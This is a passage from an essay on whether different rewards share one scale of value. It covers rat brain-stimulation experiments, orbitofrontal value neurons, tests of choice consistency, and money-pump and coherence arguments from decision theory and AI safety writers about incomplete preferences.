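This is good evidence that signals from the electrode and from the tongue are combined on one scale. It is weaker evidence that rewards meeting different needs, such as water and company, share a scale. The stimulation meets no known bodily need, and Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues think it mimics the effect of natural rewards. If it works like a sweet taste, adding it to sugar may be more like adding extra sugar than like adding a reward that meets a different need.

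### The reward mountain

Shizgal's group then measured how hard rats will work for stimulation of different strengths. A rat earns each burst by holding down a lever for a total time set by the experimenter, which the group calls the price. The rat can let go at any time to groom, rest or explore. The group plots how the share of time the rat spends working changes with the strength of the stimulation and the required time, and calls the resulting surface the reward mountain.

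The model behind it has three steps. The electrode makes nerve fibres fire, and the intensity of the reward, R, depends on the frequency of the pulses, F:

R = K × F^g / (F^g + H^g),

where K is the highest intensity possible, H is the frequency that produces half of it, and g controls how steeply the curve rises. The rat then divides R by the price, P, to get the payoff from working. (The full model also includes the effort of holding the lever.) Lastly, it compares this payoff with E, the payoff from everything else it could do:

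share of time spent working = (R/P)^a / [(R/P)^a + E^a],

where a measures how sharply the rat responds to the difference. If K is 10, H is 50 pulses a second, g is 4, a is 2 and E is 1, the rat divides its time as follows.

| Pulses per second | Reward intensity | Time working at a price of 2 seconds | At 10 seconds | At 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.6 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.0 | 86% | 20% | 2% |
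| 100 | 9.4 | 96% | 47% | 5% |
| 200 | 10.0 | 96% | 50% | 6% |

The rat works nearly all the time when stimulation is strong and easy to earn, and less as it becomes weaker or harder to earn. Because this decline is gradual, the rat isn't simply picking the better activity and sticking to it. It could still be maximising a single quantity if, for instance, the first few minutes of rest are worth more than later ones.

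Charles Gallistel's team found the S-shaped growth of reward in earlier experiments that let rats divide their time between two levers. Rats in such experiments tend to divide their time in proportion to the reward they get from each lever. If both levers deliver equally many bursts of stimulation but a rat spends three quarters of its time on one, that lever's bursts are presumably worth three times as much to it. James Simmons and Gallistel found that, above a certain frequency, stimulating the nerve fibres faster still made them fire more but didn't make the rats value the stimulation more.

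This supports the critics' first premise better than an argument from how fast nerve cells can fire, because it measures a ceiling on the value itself. The ceiling also produces near-ties. In the table, doubling the frequency from 100 to 200 pulses hardly changes what the rat does. But the ceiling applies to a single burst. Hernandez and colleagues note that rats don't get tired of stimulation as they do of food, so the reward isn't regulated around a set point, and a rat can always add to its total by earning another burst.

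Beyond a certain length, making a burst longer also stops making it more rewarding. Hernandez and colleagues explain this by supposing that the rat remembers only the peak of each burst. If so, the rat doesn't add up reward from moment to moment, whereas the standard formula for return does. A model would have to treat the whole burst as one step with a single reward.

The ceiling may not be fixed. Hernandez and colleagues found that cocaine made rats willing to work two to four times as much for stimulation. Cocaine might raise K, or it might make the work seem less demanding. The method can't distinguish these explanations, because tripling every R has the same effect on R/P as dividing every P by three. By contrast, a drug that made the brain more sensitive to weak stimulation would lower H and move the mountain along the strength axis.

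Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues used this difference to test whether all such rewards pass through dopamine neurons. For nearly forty years, the main theory had been that electrical stimulation produces reward by exciting other fibres, which then excite dopamine neurons. The team gave a drug that slows the removal of dopamine to rats whose dopamine neurons they could activate directly with light. The mountain moved along both the strength and price axes. When rats in an earlier study worked for electrical stimulation, the same drug had moved the mountain only along the price axis. If the electrical reward passed through dopamine neurons in the same way, we would expect the mountain to have moved along both axes in that study too.

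The team concluded that dopamine neurons and the electrically stimulated fibres are parallel routes to reward that join further on. They inferred this junction from their model, not from recordings. If they are right, a rat could have a common scale for rewards that isn't dopamine.

### Value signals in the cortex

The most likely places for a common scale of value are two neighbouring regions at the front of the brain: the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Harvard University's *Attention shoppers* (2006) reported that Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad had found orbitofrontal neurons that encode the value of different goods on a common scale. They recorded from monkeys choosing between juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two of apple, prefers four of apple to one of grape, and is indifferent between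 one of grape and three of apple. A drop of grape is then worth three of apple to that monkey.

Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, and others signalled which juice the monkey chose. A third group tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, so a neuron in this group should respond equally to one drop of grape and three of apple. The neurons' responses didn't depend on which juice was on the left, so they weren't just preparing a movement.

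In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) reported that these values also stayed the same when the alternative changed. Harvard University's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares this to a diner whose neurons respond the same way to steak whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. If every dish keeps its own value, preferences can't be circular.

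But an earlier study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz had found that neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that in most later findings the neurons' responses also depend on the alternatives. They think such neurons signal a preference that the brain has already formed, which leaves open how the brain formed it.

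Part of the conflict may come from neurons adjusting to the range of rewards on offer, as dopamine neurons do. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) describes orbitofrontal neurons whose response to each extra unit of value shrinks as the range grows. Suppose the neurons for each juice fire 50 spikes a second for the largest offer of that juice. If the largest offers are 2 drops of grape and 10 of apple, then 1 drop of grape produces 25 spikes a second and 4 drops of apple produce 20. If the experimenter raises the largest grape offer to 4 drops, 1 drop of grape produces only 12.5, and an animal that only compared firing rates would switch to apple. The study found that changing the range didn't alter preferences, so some later stage must correct for the change in firing. Preferences can therefore be stable even though these neurons signal value relative to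 the range.

Studies of people cover more kinds of reward. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Levy and Glimcher (2011) scanned the brains of hungry and thirsty volunteers as they made risky choices about money, food and water. Activity in partly separate networks followed the values of food and money, but the ventromedial prefrontal cortex represented both on a common scale. In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) combined the results of many scanning studies and identified part of the same region as the main site of this scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) describes a study in which activity there followed the rate at which each person traded money for the sight of attractive faces.

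A scanner averages over a great many neurons, so food and money could activate the same spot through different cells. The brain may even need to keep rewards separate in this way. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (2021) argues that rewards share a scale but do not turn into a general currency, because an animal that knew only that something was worth 6 wouldn't know whether to bite it or drink it. In one experiment, a pleasant taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced activity over the same range. Vamplew and his colleagues recommended this arrangement, a list whose items stay separate. But because the items share the same units, the brain can also compare them, as the case for a single number requires.

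Hayden and Niv doubt that the signals represent value at all. Some orbitofrontal neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and the activity of most is unrelated to value. Neurons that only identified juices could produce this pattern. If a neuron responds differently to three juices for reasons unrelated to their value, its responses can fall in six possible orders. One matches the order of value and another reverses it, so a third of such neurons would seem to track value by chance. Attention and the vigour of movements also increase with value, so it is hard to tell which of the three a neuron is signalling.

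Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value, their response to two new offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should resemble their response to one offer of 0.10 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had tried it. Conover and Shizgal's rats passed a similar behavioural test, which makes a common scale somewhere in the rat's brain more plausible but doesn't show whether these neurons contain it.

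Interfering with the neurons gives more direct evidence of what they do. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) found that a weak current in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the comparison of juices without changing the value of either offer. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off part of the region in mice, which made the rate at which they traded one juice for another erratic. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off a neighbouring part had no such effect. So at least one part of the region seems to help keep exchange rates steady, though we can't infer from choices between juices whether it does the same for friendship and work.

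### Choosing without a common scale

Hayden and Niv also argue that people often don't need to calculate values. Someone looking for a flat could compare rents and ignore everything else unless the rents are close. Someone using this *priority heuristic* compares the options on the most important feature, chooses the better one if the difference is large enough, and otherwise moves on to the next feature.

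Such a rule can produce choices that no utility function over flats could. Suppose the woman from the kiosk takes the cheaper of two flats if their rents differ by more than 50, and otherwise takes the larger.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size in square metres |
|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 40 |
| B | 740 | 50 |
| C | 780 | 60 |

She prefers B to A and C to B, because in each case the rents differ by only 40 and the preferred flat is larger. But she prefers A to C, because C costs 80 more. Whichever flat she takes, she prefers another, so none is an optimum or even a maximal option. This supports step 4 of the critics' argument more than the Pareto ordering did, since that ordering left her with options that no other option beat. But the circle results from a shortcut she uses, not from needs that can't be compared, and she might drop the shortcut if she noticed the circle.

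People's use of shortcuts can also mislead us about whether their utility is bounded. Few people will pay even $10 to play the St Petersburg gamble. Bernoulli explained this with a curved utility function, but according to Hayden and Niv, a function curved enough to account for what people will pay doesn't fit their other choices. A shortcut that ignores the gamble's average payout predicts their offers better.

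Sripada replies that people still need value to decide which shortcut to use. They tend to rely on a few features when those are enough to find the best option, and to weigh many when they aren't. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths modelled this as learning how much each method is worth after subtracting the time it takes, and their model predicted people's choice of method better than three simpler models did. Value therefore helps people choose a method, but that isn't the role step 5 is about. A woman may have good reasons to save time by using the rule about rents and still have no consistent ranking of the three flats.

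Learning by adjusting a policy raises a similar problem. Hayden and Niv describe an agent with four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If it learns only which actions to favour, it may end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always gets the most juice available, but its weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

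An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn in a similar way. Volunteers learned to choose the better option in two pairs, one where both options sometimes won money and one where both sometimes lost it. If the worse option in the winning pair won a coin a quarter of the time, and the better option in the losing pair lost a coin a quarter of the time, they would be worth 0.25 and −0.25 coins on average. Anyone who had learned those values should choose the first. But when the volunteers later chose between options like these, they tended to take the one that lost money. They had learned to choose that option over a worse one, and to reject the winning option for a better one.

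Sripada answers that even a policy learner uses a common currency while it learns. It can learn which course of action is better only by comparing total rewards, which may include both food and safety. Sripada is right about the algorithms, and this limits how much Hayden and Niv can infer from them. But the volunteers who preferred the losing option weren't maximising expected winnings when they chose. A common currency that operates only during learning can leave people with preferences that depend on which options they happened to learn about together.

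### When hunger and thirst change the rate

Even those who believe in a common scale for rewards agree that the exchange rates between rewards change. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes orbitofrontal neurons that respond less to the smell of a juice once the animal has drunk its fill of it.

A single utility function can still produce these changing rates if it includes the state of the body, as Sripada's account of valuation allows. We can test such a function because we can measure how long someone has gone without water before she chooses. If we work out her rates after four and eight hours without water from her choices on Monday, we should be able to predict her rate after six hours on Tuesday.

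Hayden and Niv worry that this reply can be taken too far. Experimenters can change which snack people prefer just by directing their attention to one of the options, and orbitofrontal activity changes with the preference. If we count attention as part of the outcome, and then also whatever the person last ate or looked at, value explains no more than a list of recent events would. Thirst is a better addition than most because it has a known cause and affects many choices in the same direction.

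Choices made in one state don't show whether that state is better than another. A thirsty woman's choices show how she trades water for food while thirsty, but not whether being thirsty and then drinking is better for her than never being thirsty. To find that out, we would have to let her choose between the states, perhaps by offering her a long hot walk with a cold drink at the end. A claim about the best course of life needs comparisons between states, and experiments on trading one juice for another don't provide them.

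### Testing choices for consistency

Economists can test whether someone's choices fit a utility function without looking at her brain. They offer her a series of budgets at different prices and check whether her purchases contradict each other. For example, she might have 12 coins each day to spend on bread and juice, with prices that change from day to day.

| Day | Price of bread | Price of juice | What she buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
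|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 2 bread, 5 juice | 9 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 5 bread, 2 juice | 9 |

On each day, she could have bought the other day's basket and had 3 coins left for more food. Her Monday choice therefore suggests that she prefers Monday's basket, while her Tuesday choice suggests that she prefers Tuesday's. No utility function that always rises with more food can fit both choices. If she had instead bought 8 bread and 2 juice on Monday, and 2 bread and 8 juice on Tuesday, she could not have afforded either basket on the other day, and her choices would not contradict each other.

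The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's choices from a finite number of budgets contain no such cycles, some utility function that rises with every good fits them all. The requirement that the function rise matters because a flat function would fit any choices.

Afriat also suggested measuring how inconsistent someone is by shrinking the budgets until the contradictions disappear. In the example, this happens when we cut both budgets to 9 coins, 75% of their original size, because buying the basket she didn't choose would then leave no money over. Her score is 0.75, which means she behaves as though she wasted up to a quarter of her money. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

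In the 2014 paper *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave this test to almost 1,200 Dutch adults. Each person decided 25 times how to divide money between two accounts, each equally likely to be the only one that paid out. The average score was 0.88, so removing the contradictions in a person's choices meant cutting the budgets by about 12% on average. Scores varied a good deal, and more consistent people tended to have more wealth, even after the researchers allowed for differences in income and education. People therefore come fairly close to maximising some utility function in this task, but most don't do it exactly.

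Fitting some utility function is also easier than fitting expected utility. Federico Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito later reanalysed data from three large experiments of this kind, including the Dutch one. Many people's choices were consistent with maximising utility but not expected utility. Someone can rank every pair of accounts consistently and still break the independence axiom, so a high score is stronger evidence for a single ranking than for von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

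The studies above involved only money. William Harbaugh, Kate Krause and Timothy Berry instead used bags of crisps and boxes of juice, and found that children of about 11 chose as consistently as university students, while 7-year-olds were less consistent. Keith Chen and colleagues taught capuchin monkeys to exchange metal discs for different foods. When one food became cheaper, the monkeys bought more of it, as consistent shoppers would. Nathalie Camille and colleagues found that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe made inconsistent choices more often than other people. This suggests that the region, which is active while people choose, also helps them choose consistently.

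The test can be too easy to pass. If one budget is simply larger than another at the same prices, someone who spends everything can't contradict herself, whatever she buys. Experimenters avoid this by making the budgets cross, and they check that people who chose at random would usually fail. A more basic limit is that people must choose every time. Someone who can't compare two baskets still has to pick one, and if she always picks by the same rule, she may get a perfect score. A high score over crisps and juice therefore doesn't show whether the same person could rank the life of a monk against the life of a soldier.

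### When the other options matter

Budget tests assume that a basket has the same value wherever it appears, but many experiments show that the surrounding options affect people's choices. Suppose the woman is undecided between a small cheap flat and a large expensive one. She then sees a third flat, slightly smaller and slightly more expensive than the large one. She would never take it, but people who see such a decoy become more likely to choose the flat that is clearly better than it. A utility function that gives each flat one value can't explain this, because adding a flat that nobody wants doesn't change the value of the others.

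The preferences people express also depend on how experimenters ask about them. In studies that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began in the 1970s, people compared a likely small prize with an unlikely large one, such as an 80% chance of 4 coins and a 10% chance of 40. Many chose the likely prize but asked for more money to sell the unlikely one. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it instead of looking up a value they already have. If so, a person may answer consistently within one task because she constructs her preferences the same way each time, but answer differently in another task.

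Hayden and Niv note that decoy effects are consistent with policy learning, since a tendency to choose one option is always relative to the others. They add that a model with values can also explain these effects if the brain adjusts each value to the range on offer. Suppose the first two flats rent for 700 and 900, so the difference of 200 is the whole range. A third flat at 1,000 widens the range to 300, and the same difference is now only two thirds of it. The extra rent for the large flat seems smaller, and the woman becomes more likely to take that flat. A function that included the range could predict her choices in menus she hasn't seen. But we couldn't use it to determine which of the first two flats is best for her, because the answer would depend on what else the agent had shown her.

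## Whether avoiding bad trades forces an agent to have one utility function

Circular preferences can cost people money. Many writers on decision theory and AI safety have concluded that a capable agent will end up maximising a single utility function, however many rewards it started with, because choosing in any other way would make it lose things it values. If they are right, critics of the single-utility model could be correct about the brain but wrong about how a sensible person chooses.

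In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes about a man choosing between university posts. In a simpler version, suppose the woman from the kiosk prefers olives on her pizza to mushrooms, mushrooms to onions, and onions to olives. She has an olive pizza and 20 coins, and the waiter charges 1 coin for each swap.

| Swap | Why she accepts | Coins left |
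|---|---|---|
| Olive for onion | She prefers onion to olive | 19 |
| Onion for mushroom | She prefers mushroom to onion | 18 |
| Mushroom for olive | She prefers olive to mushroom | 17 |

She now has her original olive pizza and 3 fewer coins. If the waiter keeps going, after twenty swaps she has no money and a mushroom pizza, which she likes less than the olive one. Choosing flats by rent, or by size when the rents are close, has the same weakness. A letting agent could move her from flat A to B to C and back to A, charging her for each move.

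No utility function fits her taste in pizza, because the olive pizza would need a higher utility than itself. The coherence argument generalises from cases like hers. Its main premise is that any agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about and better in none. On this argument, very capable agents wouldn't do that, so they would choose as if they had a utility function, however they worked internally.

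### Thinking ahead

The waiter's scheme works only on someone who doesn't think ahead. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the victim treats every swap as her last choice. Suppose she knows that the waiter will make the same three offers and charge only for the last. She can see that if she accepts the mushroom pizza, she will then pay a coin to swap it for olive. She would rather keep the onion than end up with olive and one coin fewer, so she takes the onion pizza, refuses the mushroom and pays nothing.

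The philosopher Johan Gustafsson accepts this objection in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), but he describes another scheme that works on people who think ahead. The waiter announces three offers in advance and stops once she accepts one. If she refuses all three, she keeps her olive pizza and pays nothing. To work out what she will do, we start with the last offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
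|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Onion | Olive | Accept |
| Second | Mushroom | Onion, from the third offer | Accept |
| First | Olive, minus a coin | Mushroom, from the second offer | Accept |

She pays a coin for a pizza she could have kept for free. Gustafsson can make the price as high as he likes by adding more rounds, as long as adding a penny to every option never changes which one she prefers.

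His argument assumes that what is rational at each point depends only on the options still ahead. Someone who could bind herself to a plan would refuse all three offers and keep both her pizza and her coin. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*, and Gustafsson argues against it. Even if it works, she has to turn down the onion pizza at the third offer, although she prefers it to olive. With circular preferences, she therefore either loses a coin or gives up a pizza she would rather have.

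She might also claim that an olive pizza she has paid to keep is a different outcome from one she could have kept for free. Gustafsson replies that outcomes count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Without a limit like this, no series of choices could be a mistake.

The case against cycles is therefore strong, but an agent without cyclic preferences may still lack a utility function. Gustafsson also offers money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity he finds only something close to a money pump, so a woman who violates it by refusing to risk betraying her friend for any sum of money may be safe from exploitation.

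The animal that kept its risk of death within a budget of 1% shows how an agent that violates independence can lose out. Suppose it gives up a berry to toss a coin between staying at home and a trip that exceeds its budget. If the trip comes up, the animal turns back, so it ends up at home either way, without the berry. An animal that foresaw this would keep its berry, so a convincing money pump for independence has to work even on agents that foresee their own choices.

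### Losing without a cycle

An agent with several rewards can end up worse off even if its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the woman choosing between a sociable evening and a quiet one also has a third option, a slightly worse sociable evening on which her friend has to leave early.

| Evening | Food | Company |
|---|---|---|
| A: sociable | 3 | 6 |
| A−: sociable, but the friend leaves early | 3 | 5 |
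| B: quiet | 8 | 2 |

If she has only a Pareto ordering of the evenings, she prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. If she has arranged A and someone offers her B instead, her preferences allow her to accept, and then to give up B for A−. She would end up with A−, when she could have kept A. Ruth Chang suggested this kind of case in 1997.

She is exposed to this loss because her preferences have a gap, meaning that she neither prefers one of A and B to the other nor considers them equally good. If she considered them equally good and A− worse than A, she would also consider A− worse than B and refuse the last swap. One forum contributor doubts that such gaps exist, and thinks that people who ignore a small improvement have a preference too slight to matter in practice. A single choice can't settle this, but over many choices a slight preference should make someone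 pick the improved option a little more often, while a gap gives her no reason to.

Unlike the woman with the pizza, this woman never has to make the losing trades. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, argued in 2023 that she can avoid the loss by never taking an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. She turned down A when she traded it for B, so this rule forbids A−, which she likes less than A, and she keeps B. Keeping B doesn't go against any of her preferences, because she never preferred A− to B.

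Thornley proves that this holds more generally if she knows which trades are coming, can predict her own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she turns down A and goes on to a choice between B and C. The rule could make her act against a preference only if it excluded B for being worse than A and left her with C, which she likes less than B. But then B and C would both be worse than A, and she would have foreseen that and kept A.

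The same rule would protect the woman with circular tastes only by making her act against her preferences. Once she has swapped olive for onion and onion for mushroom, it forbids her to pay a coin to get the olive pizza back, even though she prefers it to the mushroom one.

Thornley's rule requires an agent to remember what it has turned down. The rule allows a woman to swap the quiet evening for A− if she arranged the quiet evening first, but not if she gave up A to get it. Her options and preferences are the same in both cases, and only her past differs. Gustafsson assumes that only the options ahead matter, which rules out treating the two cases differently. A Markov reward couldn't distinguish them either, unless the description of her present situation included what she had turned down.

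It also matters whether she can foresee her later options. Suppose she gives up A for B, and the restaurant unexpectedly cancels, leaving her with A− or an evening alone with no dinner. She will now do worse than A whatever she chooses. But the same thing could happen to someone with a utility function, so we can blame her lack of information rather than her preferences.

### What the theorems assume

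Writers on AI safety have often said that theorems support the coherence argument. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded that none proves the argument's main premise.

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it doesn't close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | They require complete preferences and don't mention losing trades |
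| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | They concern beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Beliefs that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It also concerns only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | It starts with complete and transitive preferences |

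The complete class theorem comes closest, since it is about dominated policies. But it applies only to an agent that can already rank outcomes, so it doesn't cover the woman who can't rank a quiet evening against a sociable one. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness. He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, so those arguments don't apply if that axiom fails.

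One reader answered with a small theorem about an agent that has a price for every swap. Suppose it would pay to go from onion to mushroom and from mushroom to olive. If no round trip can make it lose money, it must demand payment to go from olive back to onion. Thornley replied that this rules out only cyclic preferences. Suppose someone would want 5 coins to leave the monastery for the army and 5 coins to return. Nobody can make money by sending her back and forth, so she meets the theorem's condition, but she may still be unable to rank the two lives.

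The same reader complained that nobody can list every assumption when summarising a theorem in plain English, and that critics had already pointed out that coherence doesn't require an agent to have preferences at all. The two ended up agreeing on most of the mathematics, but not on whether earlier writers had made a serious error. Either way, the argument for a single utility function assumes completeness, which is the premise that critics who believe in several irreducible rewards reject.

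Another reader tried to show that a different kind of gap in preferences could lose an agent money. Suppose someone prefers olive pizza to mushroom and mushroom to onion but can't compare olive with onion. She might choose onion over olive, pay a penny to switch to mushroom, and pay another to switch to olive. The reply was that she wouldn't choose onion if she knew these trades were coming, because she would end up paying two pennies for the olive pizza she could have had for free.

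### Committees that can veto a trade

An agent can also protect itself by keeping what it has whenever it has no preference between that and the alternative. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, described such agents in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example is an agent that prefers pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and pizza with both toppings to pizza with either alone. If it has a pizza with one topping, it won't swap it for a pizza with the other. Wentworth compares the agent to a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a swap.

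A committee like this would never trade A for B, so nobody could then get it to trade B for A−. It doesn't need to remember anything or think ahead. Wentworth shows that a committee of utility maximisers can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. In the pizza example, two members are enough. The members' utilities form a list much like a vector reward, and the veto works much like a Pareto ordering.

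Committees can also represent preferences that depend on the past. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different states that she can't move directly between. He thinks human behaviour depends a good deal on the past, and suggests that people are closer to a committee of utility maximisers than to a single maximiser.

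This is one of the most precise versions of the view that people have several irreducible rewards, but a model of a committee can fit someone's choices without showing that her mind works that way. Readers pointed out that gaps in preferences could equally come from lack of information or limits on reasoning. Strict vetoes, like Pareto orderings, also rule out many everyday trade-offs. One reader suggested that in any given decision, only a few parts of the mind are strong enough to block it.

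The committee also misses opportunities. Suppose it could swap A for B and then B for A+, a sociable evening that is better than A. If it considers one swap at a time, it vetoes the first and never reaches A+.

### Whether the parts would make a deal

Wentworth later decided he had been wrong. Nate Soares, who also works on AI safety, persuaded him that a committee's members would gain by agreeing to give up some of their vetoes. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using themselves as an example of a committee that has to share a pizza.

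| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that on 30 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it only for anchovy, and that on 60 evenings they have anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. If they both give up these vetoes, John loses 1 on each of the 30 evenings and gains 2 on each of the 60, for a total gain of 90. David gains 2 on each of the 30 evenings and loses 1 on each of the 60, so he gains nothing overall.

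John and David can do better by flipping a coin. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his only if the coin lands heads. On average, 30 evenings go from mushroom to anchovy and 30 from anchovy to pepperoni, so the net effect is 30 fewer mushroom evenings and 30 more pepperoni evenings. John and David each gain 30 on average. Whichever way the coin lands, a single utility function then fits the choices they make together.

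Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal like this is available whenever the committee prefers one option to another and can't compare either with some third option. If there is no such trio, the options fall into groups of ties that can be ranked, which gives a utility function. Only committees that already act like a single maximiser would then have no reason to change. On this account, a person with several rewards might start without a utility function but would have a reason to acquire one.

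The pair describe their argument as a sketch. It assumes that John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that they agree about which offers are likely. If John expects many swaps from anchovy to pepperoni and David expects few, there may be no coin that suits both. If they did think ahead while trading, the value of a mushroom pizza would depend on how long they had left to find someone who wanted it, so they would need to agree on a whole trading policy, not just a ranking of toppings.

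A deal between parts of one person would also need parts that can make and keep agreements. Members of a committee can sign a contract, but it isn't clear what would enforce an agreement between her hunger and her loneliness. Her existing preferences also don't determine which utility function she would end up with, since the parts could divide the gains in many ways. Because that function would come from the bargain, we couldn't have used it to predict her choices beforehand.

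Wentworth and Lorell find it puzzling that most economists think a real market, taken as a whole, has no single utility function, since someone ought to be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts. Either people are passing up large profits, or designing such contracts and persuading people to sign them costs more than it is worth. If traders haven't arranged these contracts, despite having lawyers and a strong financial incentive, we shouldn't assume that the parts of a mind have arranged similar ones.

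One reader objected with a story about a man who expects to love whichever children he has. Before they are born, he regards many possible families as equally good. Afterwards, he would refuse any reward for going back in time and having different children. A contract that filled this gap in his preferences would commit him to giving up his children for a small bonus. Most parents would surely not see that as an improvement, which suggests that refusing to trade can be part of what someone values.

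### Keeping the gaps

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, proves that an agent can keep gaps in its preferences without following a dominated strategy. Petersen's agent discards any plan still open to it that is worse than another, along with any that is exactly as good as a discarded plan. If several remain, it avoids those that were worse than one of the others at an earlier point. This rule is much like Thornley's, but it applies to whole plans and also covers situations that involve chance.

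Petersen shows that the rule protects several kinds of planner. A *naive* planner picks her favourite plan at each step without asking whether she will stick to it. A *sophisticated* planner predicts her later choices and takes them into account. A *resolute* planner keeps to her first plan, so she is safe almost by definition. For naive planners facing uncertainty, the proof also requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they would do after it. Their preferences needn't be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

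In the case of A, B and A+, Petersen's agent sees the whole route and never settles for A. It may end with either A+ or B, so it doesn't miss the opportunity that Wentworth's committee missed, and it doesn't need a contract.

Even after many choices, the rule need not make the agent act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule halfway between hay and water. Once it has set off towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but we can't infer that it preferred eating to drinking. When options appear that the agent never considered, the rule can remove some, but not all, of its freedom to choose. Suppose someone can rank monasteries against each other and regiments against each other, but can't rank any monastery against any regiment. They remain free to choose either the best monastery or the best regiment, however many offers they receive.

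One critic replied in a long comment that it doesn't matter which plans the agent might have chosen, because once it has chosen one, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, the rule merely fills the gaps in the agent's preferences at the start. Another reader added that if some agent with complete preferences could produce the same behaviour, we might as well build that agent.

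In the discussion of the post, Petersen answered that the two kinds of agent lead to different predictions. Suppose someone choosing between a monastery, a slightly better monastery and a regiment never takes the worse monastery, but might take either of the others. A utility function that gives the better monastery and the regiment the same score fits these choices. If we then offer her the better monastery, the regiment and a slightly better regiment, the function implies that she will always take the better regiment. If she has a gap, she may still choose the better monastery. The objection about building an agent has some force for an engineer, who can choose what to build. But Petersen's answer is better for describing a person, because the description must also be right about what she would have chosen from different options.

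Gambles may put further limits on gaps in preferences. Suppose the woman must choose between two sealed envelopes. A coin toss decided which one holds a place in a monastery and which holds a place in a regiment, and the left envelope also holds a banknote. However the coin fell, she can't say that the left envelope's contents are better, because she can't rank either life with a banknote against the other life without one. But the left envelope gives her the same chances of each life, plus some money. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), by Francis and Gustafsson, argues that she must therefore prefer it. If so, rationality settles some choices that her gaps seemed to leave open, but she still doesn't have to rank the monastery against the regiment.

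The disagreement about gaps comes largely from different assumptions about what agents remember and foresee.

| Argument | Foresight | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| The waiter's original scheme | None | None |
| Gustafsson's scheme | The agent knows every offer and predicts its own choices | Past refusals must not affect what it is rational to choose |
| Thornley's rule | The agent knows every offer and predicts its own choices | It remembers what it turned down |
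| Wentworth's committee | None | None, unless the past is part of the present state |
| Wentworth and Lorell's contract | None while trading, but some when making the contract | It keeps to the contract |
| Petersen's rule | The agent plans ahead, but new options may surprise it | It remembers how its plans compared earlier |

People foresee only some offers and remember only some refusals, so someone with gaps in their preferences will sometimes make losing trades. But they can prevent many of these losses by remembering what they gave up, which is much easier than ranking every possible life. Money pumps therefore give someone with several rewards a good reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but only a weak reason to fill gaps.

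### Whether agents become more coherent

Even if nothing forces an agent to have a utility function, losses from bad trades might push it towards having one. Katja Grace argued for this in the 2021 AI Impacts essay that mentioned the twitching creature. She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks what matters is whether an agent's own preferences conflict. If they do, the agent may reform them. Its designers, or a process that selects for success, may also favour more coherent versions, and coherent agents may outcompete the rest.

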